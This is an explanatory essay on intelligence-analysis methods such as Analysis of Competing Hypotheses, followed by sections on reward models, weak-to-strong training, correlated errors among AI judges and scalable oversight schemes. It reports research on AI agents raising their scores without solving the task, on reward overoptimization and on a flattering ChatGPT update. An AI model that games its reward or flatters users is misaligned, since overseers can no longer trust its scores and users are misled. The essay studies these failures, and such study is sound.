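8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new chemical plant makes weapons or fertiliser. The table shows how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. The analyst rates evidence −2 if its likelihood is below 10 percent, −1 from 10 to 39 percent, 0 from 40 to 60, 1 from 61 to 90 and 2 above 90.

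| Evidence | Chance if weapons | Chance if fertiliser | Rating for weapons | Rating for fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers guard the plant | 95% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| The plant has its own power supply | 95% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| The plant bought corrosion-resistant tanks | 95% | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Local farmers buy from the plant | 30% | 60% | −1 | 0 |
| The government denies making weapons | 99% | 99% | 2 | 2 |
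| **Total of negative ratings** | | | **−1** | **0** |

The analyst removes the government's denial at step 4, because it would be expected in either case. Fertiliser then wins by 0 to −1.

### Where the score goes wrong

Bayes' theorem gives a different answer. If the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the first three each multiply the odds of weapons by 1.9 (95/50) and the fourth halves them, so together they multiply the odds by 3.4. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the plant makes weapons is 77 percent. ACH leads to the fertiliser hypothesis because it does not count the three pieces of evidence that favour weapons.

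Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is about a particular case, and a single report will rarely refute it.

Choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence against it can work if the penalties are right. Using Bayes' theorem is equivalent to adding up penalties for each hypothesis, with a penalty of −log(p) for each piece of evidence, where p is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. With natural logarithms, the penalty is .05 for evidence with a 95 percent chance and .69 for evidence with a 50 percent chance. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) gives no penalty for either.

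The ratings also don't show how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose a soil sample from the plant contains traces of nerve agent, and the chance of finding such traces is 30 percent if the plant makes weapons and 0.1 percent if it makes fertiliser. The finding is 300 times as likely under the weapons hypothesis and should raise the odds of that hypothesis to about 1,000 to 1. An analyst using ACH would rate it −1 for weapons and −2 for fertiliser, which leaves the two hypotheses tied at −2.

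ACH has no rule for dependent evidence either. Suppose that instead of the soil sample, the analyst has an informant who says the plant makes weapons, and who would say so 50 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. The claim is rated 0 for weapons and −1 for fertiliser, which leaves the two tied at −1. If three agencies each file a report based on this informant and the analyst enters all three, the total for fertiliser drops to −3 and weapons wins clearly, although nobody has learned anything new. Bayes' theorem has the same problem if someone wrongly treats the reports as independent. The odds should be about 9 to 1 but would come out at 54 to 1.

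Finally, the ratings take no account of how common each kind of plant is, so the ACH scores would be the same if only one such plant in 20 made weapons. The evidence in the table would then imply a 15 percent chance of weapons, and fertiliser would be the better answer.

### A trial with 50 analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half solved the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

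The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes, called Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts received 12 facts about the man, such as his approximate age and the languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so Conda is the best answer.

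Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. The table combines the two papers' results.

| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe | .26 | .21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
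| Final conclusion matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of the facts | .68 | .17 |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance, so the trial does not show that ACH made the analysts less accurate. There is no sign that it helped them either. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

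Neglecting the population shares hurt accuracy on this problem. Without them, Bayes' theorem would give Acanda the highest probability, 36 percent, although it is by far the smallest tribe.

Most of the analysts trained in ACH did not follow its scoring rule. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence for and against, as most of the untrained analysts did. Only one applied the ratings consistently. The trial therefore measured what analysts do after a short course rather than how well the rule works.

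Following the rule exactly might not have helped. On the rating scale used above for the chemical plant, all four tribes get a total of −5. This may partly explain why 20 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four. A defender of ACH could fairly object that a problem on which its scores tie is a poor test of it. Real cases also rarely come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should be easier to use on a tidy problem than on a messy one.

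### Other trials

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem that splits the calculation into parts, using 147 Canadians playing the role of analysts. Neither method improved accuracy or handled correlated evidence well, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more.

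Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that people using ACH in that experiment tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Averages of the participants' judgments were also more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the gap grew with group size. Since larger groups cancel more of the individual noise, this suggests that ACH gave people shared errors.

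Karvetski and Mandel's own trial used more realistic evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence included words such as "likely" and reports from informants with coded reliability ratings. The probabilities had no objectively correct values, so the researchers tested whether each person's answers were consistent with each other and with that person's reading of the evidence. ACH brought no advantage on any of these tests.

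ACH has not done much better against confirmation bias, its original target. In an early trial with 24 participants, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, ACH reduced the bias among people without experience in analysis but not among analysts. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues had 191 law students decide which questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Both the ACH group and a group that had only read about bias chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

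In the most recent trial, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and each letter presented the case differently. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, and using ACH did not significantly change this. The trial was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. German courts already require psychologists who assess such allegations to consider alternative hypotheses, so the comparison group's work also had some structure.

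One reason for these results may be that many analysts have little confirmation bias to remove. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems in which their choice of hypothesis showed how they had weighed the evidence. About 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, 15 percent only on contrary evidence and 66 percent on both. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, 62 percent of those who saw the matrix in ACH's layout, with hypotheses as columns, chose the answer that suggested they were considering only supporting evidence. Only 39 percent did so when the hypotheses were rows, perhaps because it is easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right.

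### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

The analysts in the tribe experiment gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent. Splitting a category into parts often has this effect, and the error can be corrected without knowing the right answer.

Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3, which add up to 1.2. The true probabilities must add up to 1, so the four errors add up to .2 and average .05. Subtracting .05 from each estimate gives .15, .25, .35 and .25. This removes the average error without changing the variance of the errors, so the mean squared error falls by .05², or .0025, whatever the true probabilities are. If subtraction would make a probability negative, the method uses the closest valid set of probabilities instead. Researchers call this adjustment coherentizing.

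In the experiment, coherentizing the 50 analysts' judgments reduced their average error from .23 to .15. It also removed nearly all the difference between the ACH group and the others. Averaging all 50 coherentized judgments reduced the error to .09, 61 percent below the original .23. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

The 61 percent improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have had an error of about .13, lower than the typical analyst's even after coherentizing. Someone who repeated the population shares would have had an error of about .10, almost as low as that of the 50 analysts' averaged estimates. Still, the averaged estimates contained some useful information, because their ranking of the tribes got closer to the correct one as more analysts were included, while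 averaging random numbers had no such effect.

An analyst can also use coherence to decide how much weight to give each judge. Mandel and colleagues measured the distance d between a person's original probabilities and the coherentized ones, and set the weight to

w = e^(−5d)

In the example, d is .10, which gives a weight of .61. Someone whose probabilities add up correctly gets a weight of 1, and someone who answers 50 percent for all four tribes gets .08. In this experiment, coherence weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

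It has worked better elsewhere. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed six experiments, two with a total of 58 students and the other four with 2,858 people. The students judged the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The third answer should equal the sum of the first two, and people who know the facts are more likely to give answers that add up. In problems like the tribe one, coherence can help more directly, because the correct answer has to obey the rules of probability.

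Coherence weighting needs only two or more logically related judgments from each person, with no past outcomes or extra test questions. But Collins and colleagues found that it works less well when the way the questions are asked makes coherent answers trivial to give, and that strong weighting sometimes reduces accuracy. Coherence on one task was also of limited use for predicting accuracy on another.

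Neither method can detect errors in probabilities that are coherent. If every analyst in 2002 had given a 95 percent chance that Iraq had banned weapons and a 5 percent chance that it did not, their probabilities would have been coherent, and averaging them would have changed nothing.

### The argument over structured techniques

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticised structured techniques more broadly in 2018. They argued that a technique that corrects one bias can push analysts into the opposite one, and that splitting a judgment into many vaguely defined steps can add noise. The trials of ACH support the point about noise better than the one about overcorrection. Analysts have to decide what "consistent" means, and nearly all of those in the British trial applied their ratings unevenly. The evidence for overcorrection is suggestive but involves very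 few people. Only three of the nine Dutch participants who relied on contrary evidence alone changed their conclusion when the evidence behind it lost credibility, compared with nearly all of those who weighed both sides.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* disputes the assumptions that analysts who don't use structured techniques must be relying on flawed intuition and that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. It calls for outside scientists to test new methods in experiments before agencies adopt them.

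Practitioners often defend the techniques on grounds other than accuracy. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021) reproduces a handbook's argument that writing out each step lets colleagues review an analyst's thinking and exposes disagreements early. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends ACH for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail. The commission on Iraq had complained about unstated assumptions, and most trials did not measure whether ACH helps with those. However, 9 of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so in those cases the matrix was a poor guide to their conclusions.

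Others defend the method's accuracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), a comparison published in 2000 by Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, calls it one of the most underused tools in criminal investigation. A reader who posted notes on Hypothesis (2024) suggests that ACH may ignore supporting evidence to stop people from citing facts that fit their favourite theory but fit its rivals equally well. The reader concedes that this tendency does not seem to show up in the ACH experiments, perhaps because Heuer's ideas have already made analysts wary of it. The reader also notes that few participants in these experiments were intelligence analysts. Only three of the six samples listed included any (12, 50 and 7 analysts).

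The evidence is thin, and it doesn't justify making the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compulsory. Agencies could keep the parts that seem useful, such as listing alternatives and checking what would change the conclusion, and drop the scoring rule. They could also teach analysts to reason with probabilities. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, 53 percent of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in drawing the problem as a tree of whole-number frequencies, 83 percent did.

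### How accurate analysts' forecasts are

The demand for structured techniques came from a few famous failures, which are weak evidence of how accurate analysts usually are. In studies published in 2014 and 2018, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. Making their probabilities more extreme removed much of this error. A technique designed to make analysts doubt their conclusions could make underconfidence worse.

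Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market inside the US intelligence community had produced more accurate forecasts than conventional intelligence reports. Mandel (2019), who had urged agencies to try combining forecasts, nevertheless advised readers to be somewhat sceptical about the market's advantage and about whether the wisdom of crowds explained it. Such comparisons are difficult because intelligence reports often use words such as "likely", which someone has to turn into numbers before scoring the forecasts.

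Prediction markets produce a probability but no account of the reasoning behind it, which policymakers usually want too. IARPA's CREATE programme, which began in 2017, funded university teams to build software that helps groups reason together and write better reports. A team led by Monash University built one of these systems, BARD, which uses a Delphi-style exchange of opinions to help a group build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another. The software then calculates the probabilities. If three reports come from one informant, the group can show this in the diagram so that the software does not count them as independent evidence. The group still has to know that the reports share a source, and it has to include the right hypotheses in the diagram. BARD's developers reported that it improved reasoning and written reports in initial experiments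 on suitable problems.

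## Machine-learning models trained on human ratings

Goldberg's model of a psychologist was a weighted sum of 11 test scores, fitted to that one person's ratings. AI companies fit far larger models to the ratings of many people at once. These models, called reward models, are neural networks that score an AI system's response to a user's request. The companies then train the AI system to give responses that score highly.

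### How a reward model is fitted

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the usual procedure. Raters see several responses to the same request and compare them, and the network learns to predict their choices. If it gives response A a score of a and response B a score of b, a standard formula turns the difference into the probability that a rater prefers A:

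P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Random slips by individual raters shrink this difference but rarely reverse it. Even if only one person rates each pair, the network averages over many similar pairs.

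Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer a long, confident, wrong answer to a short, correct one. The best-fitting difference in reward scores is then 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer, and more ratings from similar people only make that estimate more precise. A reward model therefore learns the raters' judgments, including their shared errors. Developers usually test it by how well it predicts further judgments, so the test cannot detect a mistake that most raters make.

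Unlike a linear model, a network with millions or billions of parameters can learn the useful exceptions raters make, but it can also learn more complicated mistakes. It isn't given a list of cues, so nobody can check beforehand whether each cue should raise or lower the score, as Dawes did. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, length may become a cue without anyone choosing it. Pooling ratings also hides real disagreement. If 60 percent of raters want brief answers and 40 percent want detailed ones, the model scores brief answers higher.

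### A chess model that beat the players it imitated

Chess offers a clear test of whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, because games have results. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on online games from a database of about a billion. The training data contained only lists of moves and results, without the rules. They trained one model each on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500.

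A model like this gives every possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it chooses. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves in proportion to their probabilities. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

The theory assumes that all the experts face the same positions, that each move comes from a randomly chosen expert, and that the model has unlimited data. The best imitator's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model draws its moves from these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the experts' results, which cannot be better than the best expert's. Always playing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, which can beat the best expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the most probable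 move does.

Suppose players find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise pick evenly among six blunders. A model trained on their moves will also blunder 60 percent of the time if it picks each move as often as the players do, but it will always be right if it plays the most probable move. If half the players make the same blunder, however, that blunder becomes the most probable move and the model makes it every time. The method can work even with data from one player, provided that player's errors are random, much as a model of a single psychologist removed the random error from that psychologist's judgments.

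At a temperature of .001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the 1000-limit model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. The gain was over 5 points in some positions, and avoiding a few blunders can decide a game.

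Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because better players' mistakes vary less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 with added noise, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000. In positions common enough to measure, moves varied less when the rating limit was higher. However, the two successful models also stopped near 1500, so a limit on what such small models can learn from lists of moves might explain the failure equally well. Zhang and colleagues stress that the method removes errors, and that they have no evidence that it finds solutions human experts could not.

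### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested all three on facts about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the others' errors were scattered.

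Skill selection can work even when people who don't know a subject share the same misconceptions, as long as people write more about what they know. A model trained on their writing then learns about law mostly from lawyers and about medicine mostly from doctors. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. A company that assigns comparisons to raters at random loses this benefit because its raters do not choose what to comment on.

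In skill generalization, the model answers questions that none of the experts could, by combining a fact one expert knows with a fact another knows. It got 34 percent of such questions right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. Writing out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60 percent, but this splits the task into two questions, each of which some expert could answer.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

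Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied imitators that are more capable than their supervisors. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

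(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent and the model trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Stronger models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap when trained as reward models to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred. On language tasks with the largest difference in size between the two models, rewarding the stronger model for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

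The students did copy some errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging. But as Burns and colleagues point out, the strong models had already been trained on a lot of human writing about these tasks, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A model that has learned how people think might also imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors.

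### When the student corrects errors and when it copies them

Later theory explains much of this by separating errors the student can reproduce from errors it cannot. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear models. In the simplest case, with unlimited data, the supervisor's mean squared error is R + F, where R is the part the student can reproduce and F is the part it filters out. The student's error is R + A, where A is the part of the truth it cannot represent. The student therefore beats its supervisor if F is larger than A.

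A less accurate supervisor may therefore produce a more accurate student. If A is zero, a supervisor with an R of 1 and an F of 8 has a total error of 9, but its student has an error of 1. A supervisor with an R of 4 and an F of 1 has a total error of 5, but its student has an error of 4.

Supervisors' labels do not reveal R on their own. Li and Cai give an example with two possible truths that fit the same labels equally well. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and the reverse under the other, so someone has to supply correct answers for at least a few cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) quotes an inequality that relates the student's gain to how far its predictions still differ from the supervisor's labels after training, so a student that agrees with its supervisor on everything has gained nothing.

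Random errors are usually harder to reproduce than systematic ones. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student model can benefit when its teacher smooths out noise in the original data, but it inherits the teacher's systematic errors even with abundant data. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student also filters out noise, but its performance is limited by what the teacher cannot represent.

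More labels can also make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a teacher and a student of the same size, trained by the same method. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the truth, and with too many it can also learn the teacher's noise. The paper cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in large language models, where adding teacher labels eventually removed the gain.

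Whether a student model improves on a weak teacher also depends on the mix of cases in their training data. Photographs of cows usually show pastures and photographs of camels usually show deserts, so a weak model may rely on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that, in a theoretical model, a student given enough of the teacher's labels always improves on the teacher if untypical cases, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in both models' training data. If they are more common in one model's data than in the other's, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about helped in tests with ten pairs of models.

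Experiments with language models support the idea that a student model gains more when its supervisor makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The more alike the supervisor's and student's mistakes were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −.85. The correlation weakened to −.35 after adjustment for the supervisor's initial lead in accuracy, so much of the raw correlation reflects that lead. Supervisors averaged 79.2 percent accuracy, their students 82.5 percent, and students trained on correct answers 86.3 percent. The supervisors' students therefore closed about 46 percent of the gap between the first and last figures.

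In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported much larger gains on a dataset of people's preferences between chat responses. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine AI agents, working for a total of 800 hours, found a method that recovered 97 percent and also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another of the agents' methods estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels. It recovered 78 percent of the gap but then produced no clear gain on Anthropic's production data. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

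### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric lists criteria that a rater scores separately, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient when to seek urgent help. Developers increasingly have an AI judge fill in the rubric, then use the scores to train other models.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on rubrics with training on an AI judge's overall ratings. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The smaller gain is probably a better guide, because HealthBench marks answers against rubrics written by physicians and so may favour models trained this way. In the best method, the AI judge read the rubric and chose an overall score itself. Adding up the separate scores by a fixed rule did not do better, unlike in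 the hiring studies.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, did combine the scores by rule. They turned each instruction into a checklist, had an AI judge and small programs score the items, and took a weighted average. This was the only method they compared that improved the model on all five benchmarks, and they highlight gains of 3 to 6 points on three of them. Both studies support using rubrics for training, but neither tests whether people rate more accurately with one. Their findings also conflict on whether to combine scores by rule.

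### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges are cheap enough that developers can average several for every response, but they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar errors.

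Shared errors distort the scores that AI judges give. If a judge and the model it is marking make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes failed to recognise. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

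Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39. By the formula for averaging human judges, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On three other datasets, the best model beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, though identifying that model requires known answers.

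Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the models by accuracy or by estimated error rates closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

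Kohli estimates that human panels on the same tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the right answers. If most people made the same mistake, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels that included newer models. Each judge picked the better of two responses, both on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A panel's "worth" is the equivalent number of independent judges.

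| Panel | RewardBench: average judge | Majority | Worth | PKU-SafeRLHF: average judge | Majority | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 2.8 | 65% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 1.6 | 65% | 65.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 |

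The GPT, Claude and Grok models came from different companies, but their errors correlated .56 on RewardBench and .60 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was less accurate than the average model. Adding the small models to these three increased the independent evidence on both datasets and gave the highest majority accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, the three larger models were still more accurate than the mixed panel. The equivalent number of judges measures only how much the errors overlap, so a developer also has to consider how accurate the judges are.

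A panel of models can still be worthwhile when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. It estimated that the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated .53 within a model family and .34 between families, so adding another family should usually help more than adding another prompt.

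### Training a system to raise its score

Unlike Goldberg's formulas, which had no influence on the patients they scored, a reward model influences the AI system it scores. Training steers the system toward responses that score highly, including those that the reward model overrates.

Some overrating is harmless. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2. The score is too high, but picking higher-scoring responses still improves quality on average. Quality starts to fall when the search reaches responses whose errors grow faster than their quality, such as those that exaggerate the flattery raters liked in small amounts.

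Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimized responses against a small model's score, and treated the large model's score as the true quality. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

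They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far the system's responses have moved from those it gave at first. When they generated n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the change in true quality followed the curve

d(α − βd)

and when they trained the system by reinforcement learning, it followed

d(α − β log d)

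α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were .25, quality would peak at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from many more would lower quality even as the reward model's score rose. Quality improved more before declining when reward models were larger or trained on more comparisons.

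These curves don't include the effect of raters' mistakes, because the large model's scores were correct by definition. With human raters, optimization can exploit both the reward model's errors in predicting their ratings and the raters' own errors in judging quality.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the models overrated some of the same features. The problem has also affected users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

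An exact criterion that covers only some cases does not remove the problem. Wen and colleagues' agents received scores based on correct answers, but they still raised their scores without solving the problem of weak supervision. On mathematics questions, they found that the most frequent answer was often right. On coding questions, they grouped the solutions by the AI model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Restricting how often the agents could check their scores stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten checks in hundreds of hours of work.

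## Oversight schemes that break a judgment into parts

A reward model learns from people's ratings of whole responses, but hardly anyone can reliably rate a 10,000-line program or a plan for a city's transit system as a whole. In 2018, AI researchers published three schemes for training AI systems on such tasks: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. In each, people judge smaller questions with help from AI systems, and their judgments are turned into a training signal for the whole task.

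### Who judges what

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. To compare two transit designs, for example, the person might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then decide how much each consideration matters. Developers then train the AI system to give the combined answer directly. The improved system answers the subquestions in the next round, so it can gradually take on harder questions.

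Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, using a simple program in place of a person. For each problem, the AI system learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split it into parts, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these tests do not show whether people can split real tasks well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on reward models. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the recursive form of this approach. Developers train a first AI system on human ratings alone. That system helps people rate the work of a more capable one, which then helps them rate the next. A person rating a research report might have one assistant check the statistics and another check the citations before rating the whole.

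*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which one wins. Suppose one system, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice then has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

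| Scheme | Who judges the parts | How the parts become one answer | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Copies of the AI system | A person combines them | A person with several copies does better than one copy alone |
| Recursive reward modelling | Earlier AI systems | A person gives an overall rating | People with this help can rate the work correctly |
| Debate | A person judges the last disputed point | Whoever wins that point wins the debate | People judge that point correctly, and lying is harder than refuting a lie |

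### Sums and chains

Dawes's formulas add up cues, so errors in the cues partly cancel. If ten scores each equal the true quality of a piece of work plus independent noise with the same variance as the quality, one score correlates .71 with the quality, and the sum of all ten correlates √(10/11), or .95.

Many arguments, such as proofs, are instead chains that hold only if every step is right. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is .95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For the whole chain to be 95 percent reliable, each step would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable.

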